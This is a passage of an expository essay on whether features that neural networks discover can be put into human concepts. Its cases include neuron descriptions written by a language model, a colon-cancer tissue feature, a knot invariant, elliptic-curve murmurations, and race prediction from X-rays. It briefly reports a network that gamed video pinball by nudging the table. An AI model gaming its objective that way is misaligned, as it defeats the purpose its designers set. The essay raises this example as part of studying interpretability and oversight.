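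In the reviews *eLife* published alongside the paper, one reviewer doubted that the name "dual-feature selectivity" was "really a major conceptual advance", since earlier researchers had already found suppression by particular features. The reviewer also thought it unclear what the new dimensions of suppression were. Franke and colleagues replied that they had found the broader principle that, within each visual area, the features that excite neurons and the features that suppress them come from a common set. The other reviewer found the study convincing.

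Another objection was about the twins' accuracy. The twins predicted only 205 of the 394 V4 neurons (52 percent) well enough to meet the researchers' standard, compared with 98 percent in V1. The first reviewer thought this might cast doubt on the V4 results, and added that nobody had validated the twins' responses to the much larger set of photographs. Franke and colleagues attributed the shortfall to the greater complexity of V4 neurons and to missing context, such as what surrounded each picture and what came before it. They revised the text but added no analyses, and the reviewer accepted the revision.

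The 189 excluded neurons matter for translation because they may include the ones whose features are hardest to describe, and a method that begins with an accurate twin cannot reveal those features. The neurons may also have been excluded because their recordings were noisy or because the twin's architecture did not suit them.

### Descriptions written by a language model

The same V4 twins allowed a large-scale test of verbal descriptions. In *Letting the Neural Code Speak*, Lad, Franke and colleagues (2026) automatically generated descriptions for 438 V1 neurons and for the 205 V4 neurons that had met the standard for prediction.

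They used the twin to find the 15 photographs that should excite each neuron most and, for neurons with graded activity, the 15 that should suppress it most. Gemini 3.0 Pro, a Google model that processes both images and text, had captioned each photograph, with instructions to include enough detail for someone to recreate it. Gemini then summarised what the 15 had in common, using only the captions. For one V4 neuron, it described a prominent, high-contrast feature resembling an eye.

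To test a summary, the researchers had the model write 15 prompts for new pictures that fitted the summary but varied otherwise. The image generator Imagen 4.0 drew the pictures. A program then rotated each one through all angles, shifted and resized it slightly, and kept the version with the most extreme predicted response. The researchers compared that response with the predicted responses to all 1.2 million photographs. As a control, they applied the same rotations and shifts to randomly chosen photographs.

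The table gives the percentage of neurons whose response to the best picture reached the most extreme 5 percent or 1 percent of responses to photographs.

| Area and aim | Neurons | Extreme 5 percent | Random photographs | Extreme 1 percent | Random photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V4, excite | 205 | 96.1 | 8.8 | 84.4 | 0.0 |
| V4, suppress | 166 | 97.6 | 13.3 | 78.9 | 0.0 |
| V1, excite | 438 | 96.1 | 8.1 | 80.6 | 0.7 |
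| V1, suppress | 343 | 56.6 | 23.5 | 47.8 | 4.0 |

Taken at face value, these results mean that a short paragraph of ordinary English captures much of what most of these neurons respond to, even in an area for which scientists have no equation. Lad and colleagues conclude that the selectivity of single neurons can usually be put into words, but acknowledge that the descriptions "do not reveal qualitatively new tuning properties". The descriptions mention edges, stripes and contrast for V1, and combinations of curvature, texture and colour for V4, all of which neuroscientists had already documented.

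### How much the descriptions explain

No monkey saw the generated pictures. Lad and colleagues used the twin both to choose the photographs and to evaluate the pictures generated from the descriptions, so any error in its predictions for a neuron could affect both steps. They defend this approach by noting that other researchers have validated similar twins in living animals. The mouse experiments suggest that results in animals can be only modestly below a twin's predictions, since Ding and colleagues measured 75 percent where their twin had predicted 85. However, those experiments used a different species and a different network, and the mice saw images synthesised directly from the twin rather than pictures generated from descriptions.

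The captioning model, the image generator and the network underlying the V4 twin were also trained on data that overlapped heavily with ImageNet, a standard collection for training vision systems and the source of the photographs. Features common in ImageNet are therefore likely to be easy for all of these models to handle. Lad and colleagues argue that this cannot explain the whole result, because random ImageNet photographs did far worse when run through the same twin. They accept that the descriptions may not hold for other kinds of image.

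The comparison with random photographs may be flawed. The results count each neuron's best picture. If that means the best of all 15, the success rate would be high by luck alone. Among 15 unrelated photographs, the chance that at least one falls in the top 5 percent is 1 − 0.95¹⁵, or about 54 percent, even before any rotation. The control rate was only 8.8 percent, so the researchers may have scored the random photographs differently. The stricter threshold, the top 1 percent, is more informative because the corresponding chance is about 14 percent, well below the 84.4 percent for V4. By the same reasoning, the 56.6 percent for suppression in V1 would be hardly better than luck, although the 47.8 percent at the stricter threshold would still be well above it.

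Even a picture that actually excites the neuron doesn't show that the description is complete. A picture of an eye contains a dark disc, a bright highlight, a ring and a texture like skin, and the neuron might need only two of these. The image generator adds these details whether or not the description mentions them. Lad and colleagues found a related gap between the generated pictures and the neuron with the eye-like feature, which tolerated changes of background colour that the pictures did not fully reproduce.

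Rotation is a more serious problem in V1. The angle of an edge is one of the main things a V1 neuron responds to, but the generator could not reliably draw an edge at a requested angle, so the program tried every angle. As a result, a description could pass even if it gave the wrong angle or none. The 96.1 percent for excitation in V1 shows that the descriptions identified roughly the right kind of pattern, while the search supplied the detail that distinguishes one edge detector from another.

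Another analysis gives a better idea of how much the descriptions lose. For every pair of neurons, Lad and colleagues measured how similar the neurons' activity was and how similar their descriptions were. If the descriptions captured everything, the two measures would agree closely. Their correlation was 0.36 in V4 and 0.23 in V1, both far above chance. When the researchers replaced the descriptions with a vision network's representation of the original photographs, the correlations were 0.52 in V4 and 0.62 in V1. The descriptions therefore capture some of what distinguishes the neurons, but clearly less than the photographs do.

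A stronger test would try the pictures made from one neuron's description on a second neuron. If they worked equally well for both, the description would be too general. The present test covers only very high and very low activity, while most ordinary photographs produce neither. Researchers could ask people to predict from a description how a neuron will respond to ordinary photographs too.

Like the procedure for describing mug shots, the method cannot find a feature we have no words for, because the summary is based only on the captions. So the lack of new properties in the descriptions is weak evidence that the neurons respond to none. Lad and colleagues regard the rediscovery of edges in V1 as a check that the method works without prior knowledge of neuroscience. This is a reasonable check on the procedure, but the model probably learned about edge detectors from its training text, and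 it was asked about orientation, size, colour and contrast.

Plain language falls short most visibly in describing what suppresses neurons in V1. Lad and colleagues offer several explanations. Many different patterns may suppress the same neuron, so a single description cannot cover them. Everyday language may be too coarse for exact angles and spacings, or the models may be unable to draw what the words specify. If coarse language is the problem, human concepts may still be adequate, because a neuroscientist can write down an angle and a spacing that a caption would omit. The Gabor function does this with six numbers. But the suppressing images in Franke and colleagues' study varied in texture as well as in angle, spacing and phase, and a specialist reviewer could not tell from the paper what the underlying dimensions were. Those features are the best candidates in this research for something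 that human concepts leave unexplained, and they occur in V1, the visual area that neuroscientists describe best.

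## The view that some features are new concepts people can learn

Neuroscientists can describe the two-part receptive field in one sentence, using familiar terms, but nobody had identified it before a model helped reveal it. Some people take cases like this as evidence that models find concepts that are new to us but that we can learn. Researchers have taught grandmasters a few such concepts extracted from AlphaZero. The most convincing scientific cases are those in which specialists named a model's feature and then used it without the model. These cases come from colorectal cancer research, knot theory and number theory.

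### Tumour cells beside fat in colorectal cancer

Pathologists examine thin, stained slices of a removed tumour to judge how dangerous the cancer is. In stage II colorectal cancer, chemotherapy after surgery helps only a small group of patients, and doctors find it hard to tell which ones. In *Interpretable survival prediction for colorectal cancer using deep learning*, Wulczyn, Steiner and colleagues (2021) developed a model with slides from 3,652 patients with stage II or III cancer at the Medical University of Graz in Austria. One part of the model located the tumour, and another scored patches of it for risk. The researchers trained the risk score only on how long patients survived, without marking which details of the slides mattered. The model's AUROC for predicting death from the cancer within five years was 0.70 in 1,239 other patients from the same period and 0.69 in 738 more recent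 ones. These patients also came from Graz, so neither test was external.

Nine standard facts, including the patient's age and how far the tumour had spread, explained only 18 percent of the variation in the model's scores. To find out what else the scores reflected, the researchers used a separate network that judges how similar two images look to sort patches into 200 groups. The amount of each group in a patient's slides explained 73 percent of the variation in the first set of patients and 80 percent in the second. Ten of the groups explained about 60 percent.

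Three pathologists then described those ten groups. One consisted partly of out-of-focus patches, which reflects the scan rather than the tumour. The group with the highest risk showed small clumps of abnormal tumour cells beside a large amount of fat, and the researchers named it the tumour adipose feature. Its patches had an average risk score of 2.76, compared with 0.97 for the next group and 1.03 for patches with tumour cells in blood or lymph vessels, a warning sign that pathologists already knew. The amount of this feature in a patient's slides, on its own, predicted survival nearly as well as the whole model did, with AUROCs of 0.66 and 0.68.

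The feature still predicted survival when the researchers compared only tumours in a single depth category. Depth was a possible explanation because fat surrounds much of the bowel wall, so a tumour that touches fat may simply have grown deep, and doctors already use depth to stage the cancer. People could also learn to see the feature. After practising on 50 patches, two pathologists and three non-pathologists judged 200 new patches, half of which showed the feature. They were right 87 to 95.5 percent of the time.

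L'Imperio, Wulczyn and colleagues (2023), in *Pathologist Validation of a Machine Learning–Derived Feature for Colon Cancer Risk Stratification*, tested the feature without the model. Two pathologists studied and discussed the example patches and practised on other cases. They then used a microscope to examine slides from 258 consecutive patients at a hospital in Monza, Italy, without knowing the patients' outcomes. They graded the feature as absent, present in one place, present in several places or widespread, and found it in 120 patients.

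The pathologists gave the same grade 72 percent of the time. They agreed 90 percent of the time on whether the feature was widespread, a kappa of 0.69 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Earlier studies of ordinary slides had reported kappas of only 0.23 to 0.28 for tumour cells in vessels.

The table gives hazard ratios, which compare the death rates of two groups, so a ratio of 2 means twice the rate. The ranges are 95 percent confidence intervals.

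| Comparison | Death from any cause | Death from the cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Several places or widespread, against less | 1.55 (1.07–2.25) | 1.86 (0.95–3.62) |
| Widespread, against absent | 1.87 (1.23–2.85) | 2.29 (1.09–4.70) |
| Widespread, with further adjustment for age, sex, grade and other factors | 1.79 (1.14–2.81) | 2.19 (1.01–4.75) |

All the comparisons adjust for cancer stage. Only patients with the widespread grade had extra risk, and those with less of the feature died at about the same rate as those with none. The figures for death from the cancer are uncertain because they depend on only 36 deaths. The two pathologists had trained together, so others might agree less often. Google, whose researchers had led the first study, helped design this one.

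Meanwhile, pathologists in Augsburg had identified a very similar feature without a model. They call it SARIFA, short for "stroma areactive invasion front area". It requires tumour cells to touch fat cells at the tumour's advancing edge, with no inflammation or scar-like tissue between them. In *Converging deep learning and human-observed tumor-adipocyte interaction as a biomarker*, Reitsam, Grosser and colleagues (2024) found direct contact in 66.9 percent of 175 published patches that showed the model's feature, and in none of 125 patches that did not.

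They also examined 138 tumours without direct contact, 45 of which had the model's feature. Patients with these 45 tumours did not have significantly worse survival than patients with the other 93. The groups were too small to rule out a modest difference, but the result suggests that direct contact accounts for most of the risk. If so, the pathologists' definition of the category was better than the one produced by clustering.

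The feature has been linked to more than survival. Reitsam and colleagues found that two genes involved in handling fat were more active in tumours that had it. *Predicting lymph node metastasis from primary tumor histology and clinicopathologic factors* reports a similar feature in a model with a different task, predicting whether the cancer had reached the lymph nodes. *Deep learning‐based H&E‐derived risk scores in colorectal cancer*, a study of more than 4,000 patients, reports that direct contact between tumour and fat was more common in those with a high-risk deep-learning score.

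So far, however, these uses have been limited to research. All the studies of direct contact in the meta-analysis *Direct tumour–adipocyte contact / Stroma AReactive Invasion Front Area (TAC/SARIFA)* were retrospective. In 2024, Reitsam and colleagues knew of no tissue feature first found by deep learning that pathologists had adopted in routine practice.

### Natural slope in knot theory

A mathematical knot is a closed loop in space. Mathematicians tell knots apart by computing invariants, quantities that stay the same however someone bends the loop without cutting it. Some invariants describe the geometry of the space around the knot, while others come from algebra. One algebraic invariant, the signature, is a whole number with connections to four-dimensional spaces.

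Davies, Veličković and colleagues (2021), in *Advancing mathematics by guiding human intuition with AI*, suspected that the two kinds of invariant were related in a way nobody had noticed. They trained a network to predict a knot's signature from a list of geometric measurements. The network was right for 78 percent of the knots held out for testing, against a baseline of 25 percent, and was never off by more than 2.

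A relationship therefore probably existed. To find out which measurements it involved, the researchers used gradient attribution, as Goodfire did with the Alzheimer's classifier, and gave each input *xᵢ* a score:

*rᵢ* = (1/*n*) Σ |∂*L*/∂*xᵢ*|

Here *L* is the network's error on one knot, and the sum runs over all *n* knots in the data. Three inputs stood out, and a new network given only those three did as well as the original.

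All three inputs describe a tube around the knot. A meridian is a loop around the tube, and a longitude is a loop along its length. In the geometry that mathematicians use for most knots, the surface of the largest tube is flat, so they can cut it open and unroll it into a parallelogram. The first input is the longitudinal translation λ, a real number that describes one side of the parallelogram. The other two are the real and imaginary parts of the meridional translation μ, a complex number that describes the other side.

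When the researchers plotted these numbers against the signature, they saw a curved pattern. They found that they could straighten it by defining a new quantity, the natural slope:

slope(*K*) = Re(λ/μ) = λ Re(μ) / |μ|²

The slope measures how far the parallelogram is from being a rectangle. If you leave a meridian at a right angle and walk straight along the tube until you meet it again, you will have travelled one longitude minus some number of meridians, and that number is the slope. A linear model with the slope as its only input was also right 78 percent of the time.

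The slope is usually close to twice the signature. For the knot that mathematicians label 12a52, λ is 27.72 and μ is −1.28 + 0.51*i*, which gives a slope of about −18.6. The signature is −8, so twice the signature is −16. The researchers' first conjecture was that the volume of the space around the knot limits the gap between the two:

|2σ(*K*) − slope(*K*)| < *c*₁ vol(*K*) + *c*₂

Here σ is the signature, and *c*₁ and *c*₂ are constants. Several large data sets supported the conjecture, including one with about 1.7 million knots, but the researchers disproved it with knots they constructed for the purpose. *The signature and cusp geometry of hyperbolic knots* (Davies, Juhász and colleagues, 2021) explains why it fails. Adding *q* full twists to three strands that run in the same direction changes the slope by about −9*q*, but changes twice the signature by only about −8*q*. The gap therefore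 grows with every twist, while the volume stays below a fixed limit.

The theorem that they eventually proved includes another measurement, the injectivity radius, which is roughly how narrow the space around the knot becomes at its tightest point:

|2σ(*K*) − slope(*K*)| ≤ *c* · vol(*K*) · inj(*K*)⁻³

Heavy twisting makes the radius very small, so the permitted gap can grow. From the knots they computed, the researchers know that *c* must be at least 0.234, and they suggest that 0.3 may be enough. They also proved a version that replaces the radius with a correction for certain short loops.

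Mathematicians can now use the slope for purposes unrelated to the network. The theorem narrows down which ways of cutting out the tube and gluing it back differently can produce a space without the usual geometry. It also limits how simple a surface in four dimensions can be if the knot forms its edge. Davies and colleagues note that other mathematicians had defined quantities resembling the slope but had not linked them to the signature.

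### Murmurations of elliptic curves

An elliptic curve is a kind of cubic equation, such as *y*² + *y* = *x*³ − *x*. Number theorists want to know how many solutions it has in which *x* and *y* are both fractions. That number is finite if the curve's rank is 0 and infinite if the rank is higher, but no known algorithm finds the rank of every curve.

One source of clues is arithmetic with remainders. For a prime *p*, number theorists count the pairs of numbers from 0 to *p* − 1 for which both sides of the equation leave the same remainder on division by *p*. They add one solution "at infinity" to get a total *N*ₚ, and define

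*a*ₚ = *p* + 1 − *N*ₚ

The curve above has 16 solutions for *p* = 11, so *N*₁₁ is 17 and *a*₁₁ is −5.

*Murmurations* (He, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes training a logistic regression to predict a curve's rank from a list of these values. With 20,000 curves of each rank, it separated rank 0 from rank 1 with a precision of 0.961, and rank 0 from rank 2 with 0.996. The Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer conjecture, which grew out of computer experiments in the 1950s, already relates rank to a weighted sum of the same values, so the model's success was not itself a discovery. But it gave a reason to compare the values for curves of different ranks, and a simple way to do that is to average them.

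A second technique pointed to the same pattern. Principal component analysis finds the weighted sum that varies most across a data set. The researchers applied it to curves described by 564 values each, without including the ranks. The resulting sum separated rank 0 curves from rank 1 curves, and its weights rose and fell in a wave as the primes increased.

The averages showed the wave directly. For each prime, the researchers computed

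*m*(*p*) = (1/|*S*|) Σ *a*ₚ(*E*)

where *S* is a set of curves *E* whose ranks are all even or all odd. The curves in a set also have similar conductors, the conductor being a whole number that measures a curve's complexity. For conductors from 200 to 400, the averages at three primes were:

| Prime | Even rank | Odd rank |
|---|---|---|
| 13 | 0.77 | −2.26 |
| 53 | −1.48 | 1.51 |
| 97 | 0.70 | −1.79 |

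Number theorists had expected curves of higher rank to have more solutions, which would make their values lean consistently negative. Instead, the averages swung between positive and negative. The researchers then graphed curves with conductors from 5,000 to 10,000, 10,000 to 20,000 and 20,000 to 40,000, and rescaled the graphs to the same width. The peaks fell in the same places, although the sets had no curves in common. The researchers called the pattern murmurations, a word for flocks of starlings in flight.

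*Variations on murmurations* (Martin, 2025) reports that extensive computations by Andrew Sutherland then clarified the pattern and indicated that it occurs in other families of mathematical objects. Nina Zubrilina proved that it exists in one large family of modular forms, functions closely related to elliptic curves. Other mathematicians have since proved versions for several more families. *Murmurations for elliptic curves ordered by height* (2025) explains that the proofs have concentrated on modular forms and their relatives because mathematicians have formulas for calculating the averages in those families.

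The original case, elliptic curves, is harder. In *Murmurations and ratios conjectures* (2024), Alex Cowan derived a form of murmurations for elliptic curves, but he ordered the curves by the size of their coefficients instead of by conductor, and the result depends on unproved conjectures. *Murmurations in Short Intervals for Elliptic Curves Ordered by Height* (2026) reports that nobody has proved an explicit formula for the murmurations of elliptic curves. Number theorists can state the pattern exactly and find it in new data, but they do not fully know why elliptic curves have it.

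### How models and people divided the work

The cancer study relied most on machines. One network scored the patches for risk and another grouped them by appearance, so the pathologists received sets of similar images that the researchers had already ranked by risk. The pathologists had to describe what the images had in common, and later devise a grading scale and learn to apply it. Even here, researchers did not read the feature out of the survival model, since a different network had formed the groups.

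In the knot study, the network provided evidence that a relationship existed, and the researchers used attribution scores to narrow a long list of inputs to three. They had chosen the question and the inputs, and every input already had a name. They also devised the formula for the slope, found the counterexamples and proved the theorem. As with the aftershock models, equal accuracy does not show that the network computed the slope.

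Machine learning contributed least to the discovery of murmurations. People decided to represent curves by their *a*ₚ values, sort them by conductor and average them by rank. More advanced techniques also detect the pattern, but He and colleagues report that quantities number theorists already knew dominate the techniques' output. They credit the discovery to an "AI-human hybrid", and recall experts saying that someone could have spotted the pattern in the data available in the 1950s.

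*Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026) proposes a "Birch Test" for discoveries by AI, which requires, among other things, that the AI produce the discovery without human involvement. According to the paper, no major conjecture raised by AI has passed. AI systems have started to do more of the work on existing problems. Halverson (2026), in *Pre-Strings Lectures on Artificial Intelligence*, describes how an OpenAI model produced a counterexample to a 1946 conjecture by Paul Erdős, and how nine mathematicians then checked and explained the counterexample. But that conjecture already specified what to look for, whereas nobody had specified the slope or the murmurations in advance, and people had to recognise that they were worth defining.

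The three cases are limited evidence about overseeing more capable systems, because the people involved were experts in the model's subject and could check their ideas against survival records, computations or proofs. An auditor may have neither advantage when she examines an unfamiliar feature in a system that outperforms her.

### Whether a concept defined in old terms is new

Critics can point out that all three discoveries have short definitions in existing terms. Pathologists already had the concepts of tumour cells and fat, the slope is a ratio of two known quantities, and murmurations are averages of values that number theorists had studied for decades. If a concept is new only when existing concepts cannot express it briefly, these discoveries look like combinations of familiar concepts.

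Defenders can reply that this standard would rule out most new concepts in mathematics, because mathematicians usually define new terms using old ones. A prime number, for example, is a whole number greater than 1 whose only whole-number divisors are 1 and itself. Anyone who can divide can understand that definition, but they couldn't tell just from knowing how to divide that these numbers deserve a name. Similarly, people could write thousands of short formulas using λ and μ, and nearly all of them would be useless. Mathematicians could define the slope using existing terms, but they couldn't tell from those terms alone why they should choose it over the other formulas.

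This is a good argument for the value of the models, but it supports a weaker claim about the gap between human and machine concepts. The Augsburg pathologists singled out contact between tumour and fat from their own experience, and anyone who took the right averages could have found the murmurations. People had overlooked these patterns, but they had the means to describe them. An overlooked feature can be as dangerous to an auditor as one nobody can describe, since she has no warning of either, but it is much easier to deal with because she can learn it once someone points it out.

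The tumour fat feature is the strongest candidate for a new concept in the stricter sense, because its short description does not settle which patches belong. There is no agreed limit on how close to fat the tumour cells must be, and some patches in the group showed inflammation or nerve tissue that merely resembled cancer. *Predicting lymph node metastasis from primary tumor histology and clinicopathologic factors* says there may be no precise definition that fits every patch in a group of this kind. People learned the category from examples, and the words only summarise it. However, the boundary may be vague because the clustering is flawed, not because the category is too subtle for words. The Augsburg pathologists' definition is more precise and may also identify at-risk patients more accurately.

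## The view that some features will stay beyond human concepts

People learned to recognise the tumour fat feature, but other features may be harder to teach. Boge (2024), in *Functional Concept Proxies and the Actually Smart Hans Problem*, argues that neural networks may succeed in science by responding to features that no human has a concept for. The obvious places to look for such a feature are the predictors of sex from retinal photographs and of race from X-rays, which have puzzled doctors for years.

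### Parts that do the work of concepts

Boge, a philosopher of science, doubts that neural networks have concepts of their own yet. On the modest account he adopts, a concept is a fairly stable representation that its owner can revise and combine with others. One of his examples is Alex, a parrot who could report whether two objects matched in colour or shape, even when he had never seen them before. The best explanation is that Alex had a small set of linked concepts, in which colours contrast with one another and combine with shapes.

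A network may contain what Boge calls a functional concept proxy. A part of a system is a proxy relative to a set of tasks if it plays the same causal role as a concept in every task in the set but fails to do so in at least one task outside it. Researchers can test the causal role by switching the part off. In a 2018 study that Boge discusses, Bau and colleagues found units associated with trees in a network that generates pictures. The more of these units they set to zero, the fewer trees appeared. Other units produced meaningless bars and greyish-violet smudges. Boge takes the smudges as a sign that the network had learned which pixels tend to occur together, not what a bed or a tree is.

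His scientific examples come mainly from physics. Particle physicists often recognise a short-lived particle by its mass, which they calculate from the energies and momenta of the particles it decays into. Chang and colleagues trained a network to detect a hypothetical particle in simulated collisions. When they reweighted the data so that mass no longer indicated whether the particle was present, the network did no better than chance. In a second simulation, its performance fell to chance only when they also removed information about the angles at which electrons and positrons flew off. The network had apparently learned to calculate both quantities from the collision data.

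Another network, SciNet, compressed a pendulum's past positions into three numbers and used them to predict its motion. One number tracked the damping and another the spring constant, the two quantities that physicists use in the equation of motion. The third hardly varied, because the other two were enough for the prediction.

### The Actually Smart Hans Problem

Clever Hans was a horse who seemed to do arithmetic by tapping his hoof but was reading subtle cues from his trainer. Machine learning researchers use his name for the problem of networks that rely on shortcuts, as some have done when reading chest X-rays. Boge describes a network that outscored people at video pinball by repeatedly nudging the virtual table, which would end the game on a real machine.

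He calls the opposite case the Actually Smart Hans Problem. It arises when a network's proxies track features that people find difficult or impossible to recognise, but that hold across large datasets and are very useful for prediction. Scientists would then lack the concepts to understand why the network succeeds or to build comparable theories.

Boge's evidence that such features exist comes from adversarial examples, inputs altered slightly to make a network fail. In a famous case, noise too faint for people to notice made a network label a panda as a gibbon. Ilyas and colleagues concluded in 2019 that networks are vulnerable to such changes because they respond to patterns that people don't see but that generalise well. Boge argues that some of those patterns could be scientifically valuable.

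He also cites AlphaFold2, the Google DeepMind system that predicts the shape of a protein from its sequence. In a 2020 competition, two thirds of its predictions were as accurate as laboratory measurements. Scientists can clearly predict more with it than they can explain, but nobody has shown that an unnamed feature is responsible. The designers built in information about evolution, geometry and physical forces, and Boge himself reports that specialists found nothing fundamentally new in the approach.

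The physics examples have a different weakness. Researchers could identify mass and damping inside the networks because they already had those concepts. Boge concedes this about SciNet, whose numbers were easy to interpret only because physicists knew which quantities to plot them against. The examples show that networks form useful proxies on their own, but every proxy in them matches a concept people already had.

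Boge's claim is also weaker than the view that some features will always be beyond us. He calls the problem contingent and says that nobody has the relevant concepts "(yet)". Physicists once had no concept of spin or entanglement either, and acquired both after a long exchange between theory and experiment. He is pessimistic because a network that replaced quantum physics might require many new concepts at once. He adds that a network with only proxies for concepts could not teach us what it had found, though he expects this obstacle to shrink if later systems acquire real concepts. *Digging deeper with deep learning* makes the similarly cautious argument that the conditions under which a deep network gives people explanatory understanding are hard to satisfy.

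### Sex from retinal photographs

Poplin and colleagues reported their AUROC of 0.97 in 2018. Dieck, Ibarra and colleagues (2020), in *Factors in Color Fundus Photographs That Can Be Used by Humans*, pointed out that nobody had replicated the finding. Korot and colleagues came close in 2021, with 0.93. According to the review *Comparing code-free and bespoke deep learning approaches in ophthalmology*, the accuracy of Korot's network was 86.5 percent before it fell in the external test.

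*Assessment of patient specific information in the wild on fundus photography* (Munk, Kurmann and colleagues, 2021) reports a score of only 0.80 for predicting sex from photographs of a mixed group of patients at an eye clinic, despite using 135,667 images. Three-dimensional scans of the retina raised the score to 0.90, so some of the difference between the sexes seems to lie in the depth of the tissue, which photographs show poorly.

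Maps of the image regions that influenced the networks have not settled where researchers should look. Korot and colleagues' network relied noticeably on the foveal region, while Munk and colleagues' work pointed to the optic disc.

Yamashita and colleagues took the opposite approach, starting with named measurements. *Three-year changes in sex judgment using color fundus parameters* reports their first score, an AUROC of 0.779 in young adults. In the photographs, women's retinas were greener and bluer, the optic disc was more oval, and the artery running up and outwards from the disc lay closer to the fovea. Their later model used 42 measurements and scored about 0.80.

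How much of the signal do these measurements explain? The answer depends heavily on the scale. A score of 0.80 covers about two thirds of the distance from chance to 0.97. But the last few points of AUROC are much harder to gain than the first. If a model's scores follow bell curves of equal width for men and women, the AUROC corresponds to a gap *d* between the two averages, measured in standard deviations:

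AUROC = Φ(*d*/√2)

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The best network's gap is about 2.7, and the named measurements' gap is about 1.2. When cues are independent, their squared gaps add, so the squared gap is a reasonable measure of how much evidence a model has. By that measure, the named measurements supply about a fifth of the evidence the best network uses.

The unexplained share depends just as much on which network is used for comparison. It is about a third with Korot and colleagues' network, which scored 0.93, and zero with Munk and colleagues', which scored 0.80. None of these comparisons uses the same photographs for both models, and photographs of healthy volunteers may be easier to classify than those of clinic patients. The unexplained share could therefore be anywhere from most of the signal to very little of it.

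### Race from X-rays

Radiologists widely assume that they cannot tell a patient's race from a scan. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race. They define race as a social, political and legal category, and stress that people often confuse it with genetic ancestry. On three large collections of chest X-rays, one network design identified Black patients with AUROCs of 0.98 to 0.99. In external tests, AUROCs ranged from 0.91 to 0.98, depending on the racial group and the hospitals. Networks also reached 0.81 on mammograms and up to 0.90 in external tests on chest CT scans.

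The researchers then checked whether suspected cues could explain the result. In some tests they predicted race from a cue without using the image, and in others they removed the cue from the image or the sample.

| Suspected cue | Check | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Body build | Predict race from body mass index alone | 0.55 |
| Disease | Predict race from diagnoses alone | 0.61 at most |
| Disease | Use X-rays only from patients with no finding | 0.91 to 0.95 |
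| Bone density | Clip the brightest parts of the X-ray | 0.94 to 0.96 |
| Breast density and age | Predict race from both, for mammograms | 0.61 |
| Several cues together | Predict race from age, sex, disease and body build | 0.65 at most |

However, when Gichoya and colleagues trained a model on data with an equal distribution of diseases, it scored only 0.75. The drop may reflect a smaller training set, since balancing a data set usually means discarding images, but this result does less than the other checks to rule out disease as a partial explanation.

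Damaging the images lowered the networks' scores surprisingly little. Scores stayed above 0.95 at a resolution of 160 by 160 pixels and were still better than chance at 4 by 4. Added noise reduced them to between 0.74 and 0.80, and blurring to between 0.64 and 0.72. When the researchers filtered out the broad shapes and kept only fine texture, the networks still performed well on pictures that the radiologists on the team could not recognise as X-rays.

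No one could trace the signal to one part of the image either. Networks did worse with only the lungs or only the rest of the image than with both. Covering the regions that saliency maps highlighted lowered the score, but never below 0.67. In most cases, networks scored almost the same on a ninth of the image as on the whole image.

### The part played by the camera

A signal that is present everywhere could come from the body or from how hospitals take and process X-rays. Gichoya and colleagues thought the second unlikely because their networks still worked when all the images came from one hospital or one type of equipment, and because in two collections every patient had passed through the same locations and procedures, "presumably independently of race".

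Later research weakens that presumption. *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* (Sutariya and Petersen, 2026) cites a 2024 study by Lotter as showing that technical settings contribute heavily to the detection of race. One of these settings is view position, such as whether the beam passes through the chest from the front, the back or the side. Staff often choose the view based on whether a patient can stand, so it may differ between racial groups even within one hospital.

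*Ability of artificial intelligence to identify self-reported race in chest x-ray* (Burns, Zaiman and colleagues, 2023) tested how well a model could predict race without seeing any anatomy. For each of 298,827 X-rays, the researchers counted the pixels of each shade of grey and discarded the image. A model trained on these counts could still predict race to some extent. The paper reports a best AUROC of 0.77 and lists that model's accuracy as 68.5 percent. These two figures are probably swapped, because a second model given the same data had an accuracy of 77.0 percent and an AUROC of 0.68. Even an AUROC of 0.68 means that the overall mix of greys carries some of the signal. That mix depends on both body build and the X-ray machine, so the result does not show where the signal comes from.

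Burns and colleagues also gave a network full images from one scanner model, with the tube voltage fixed and the exposure kept within a narrow range. It scored 0.99, the same as without these restrictions. Scanner model, voltage and exposure therefore cannot explain most of the result. View position and the software that processes the image may still contribute.

Sutariya and Petersen measured how much information about race remains in a network trained only to diagnose disease. They used only frontal views, froze the trained network and fitted a race classifier to its internal activity. The classifier's AUROC was 0.64, or 0.62 in an external test. Cropping the X-rays to a box around the lungs lowered the external score to 0.59 and barely affected diagnosis, though it did not change the score on images from the original hospital. These scores are far below 0.97, but they measure only how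 much of an X-ray's information about race the diagnostic network retains. A larger model trained on images and text may retain more, since *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* reports that such a model encoded race much better than radiologists could detect it.

In *An investigation into the causes of race bias*, networks that classified race from magnetic resonance images of the heart relied mainly on regions outside the heart. When the researchers cropped the images tightly around the heart, accuracy fell almost to chance. This showed where the feature was, though not what it was. No one has yet located the feature that networks use to classify race from chest X-rays.

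### Three readings of a feature nobody has explained

Once researchers have ruled out an artifact, an unexplained feature could mean that nobody has tried hard enough to name it, that it is a sum of many weak familiar cues, or that no human concept fits it. In all three cases, the network could score well and researchers could still fail to identify the feature. But the results should differ when researchers measure more named properties on the same images the network uses, and when they try to teach people the task.

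| Reading | Score from named measurements | People who study examples |
|---|---|---|
| Too little effort | Catches up with the network after a few good additions | Learn most of the task once someone points out the cue |
| Many weak familiar cues | Rises slowly, with no large jump | Learn part of the task, because nobody can weigh so many cues at once |
| No human concept fits | Levels off well below the network | Learn little, even from exaggerated examples |

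Lack of effort is a serious possibility in both cases. Delavari and colleagues tried only 14 hypotheses about the retina and trained their volunteers for only about 15 minutes. The tools are also weak, so a search will often fail even when there is a familiar concept to find. *Emergence of Concepts in DNNs* (2022), a philosophical review of methods for finding concepts inside networks, concludes that our ability to identify them is "severely limited".

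For the retina, the evidence so far is most consistent with a network that combines many weak cues. Delavari and colleagues found a difference of 0.27 standard deviations in the number of vessel branches, which alone would give an AUROC of about 0.58. By the formula above, a model would need almost a hundred independent cues of that size to reach 0.97, or about 60 to reach 0.93. Real measurements overlap, as vessel length and branch count do, so the true number would be higher. Ophthalmologists could understand every cue on such a list and still be unable to match the network's accuracy by eye.

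The X-ray results are harder to reconcile with that account. Gichoya and colleagues found that a network scored almost as well on a ninth of the image as on the whole. If the signal consisted of many independent cues scattered evenly over the chest, a ninth of the image would contain a ninth of the evidence, and the score would fall from 0.97 to about 0.73. The network must be using something that repeats across the image, such as a texture, a pattern of contrast or a trace of the processing. It might still be a set of weak cues, but each of them would have to be present nearly everywhere.

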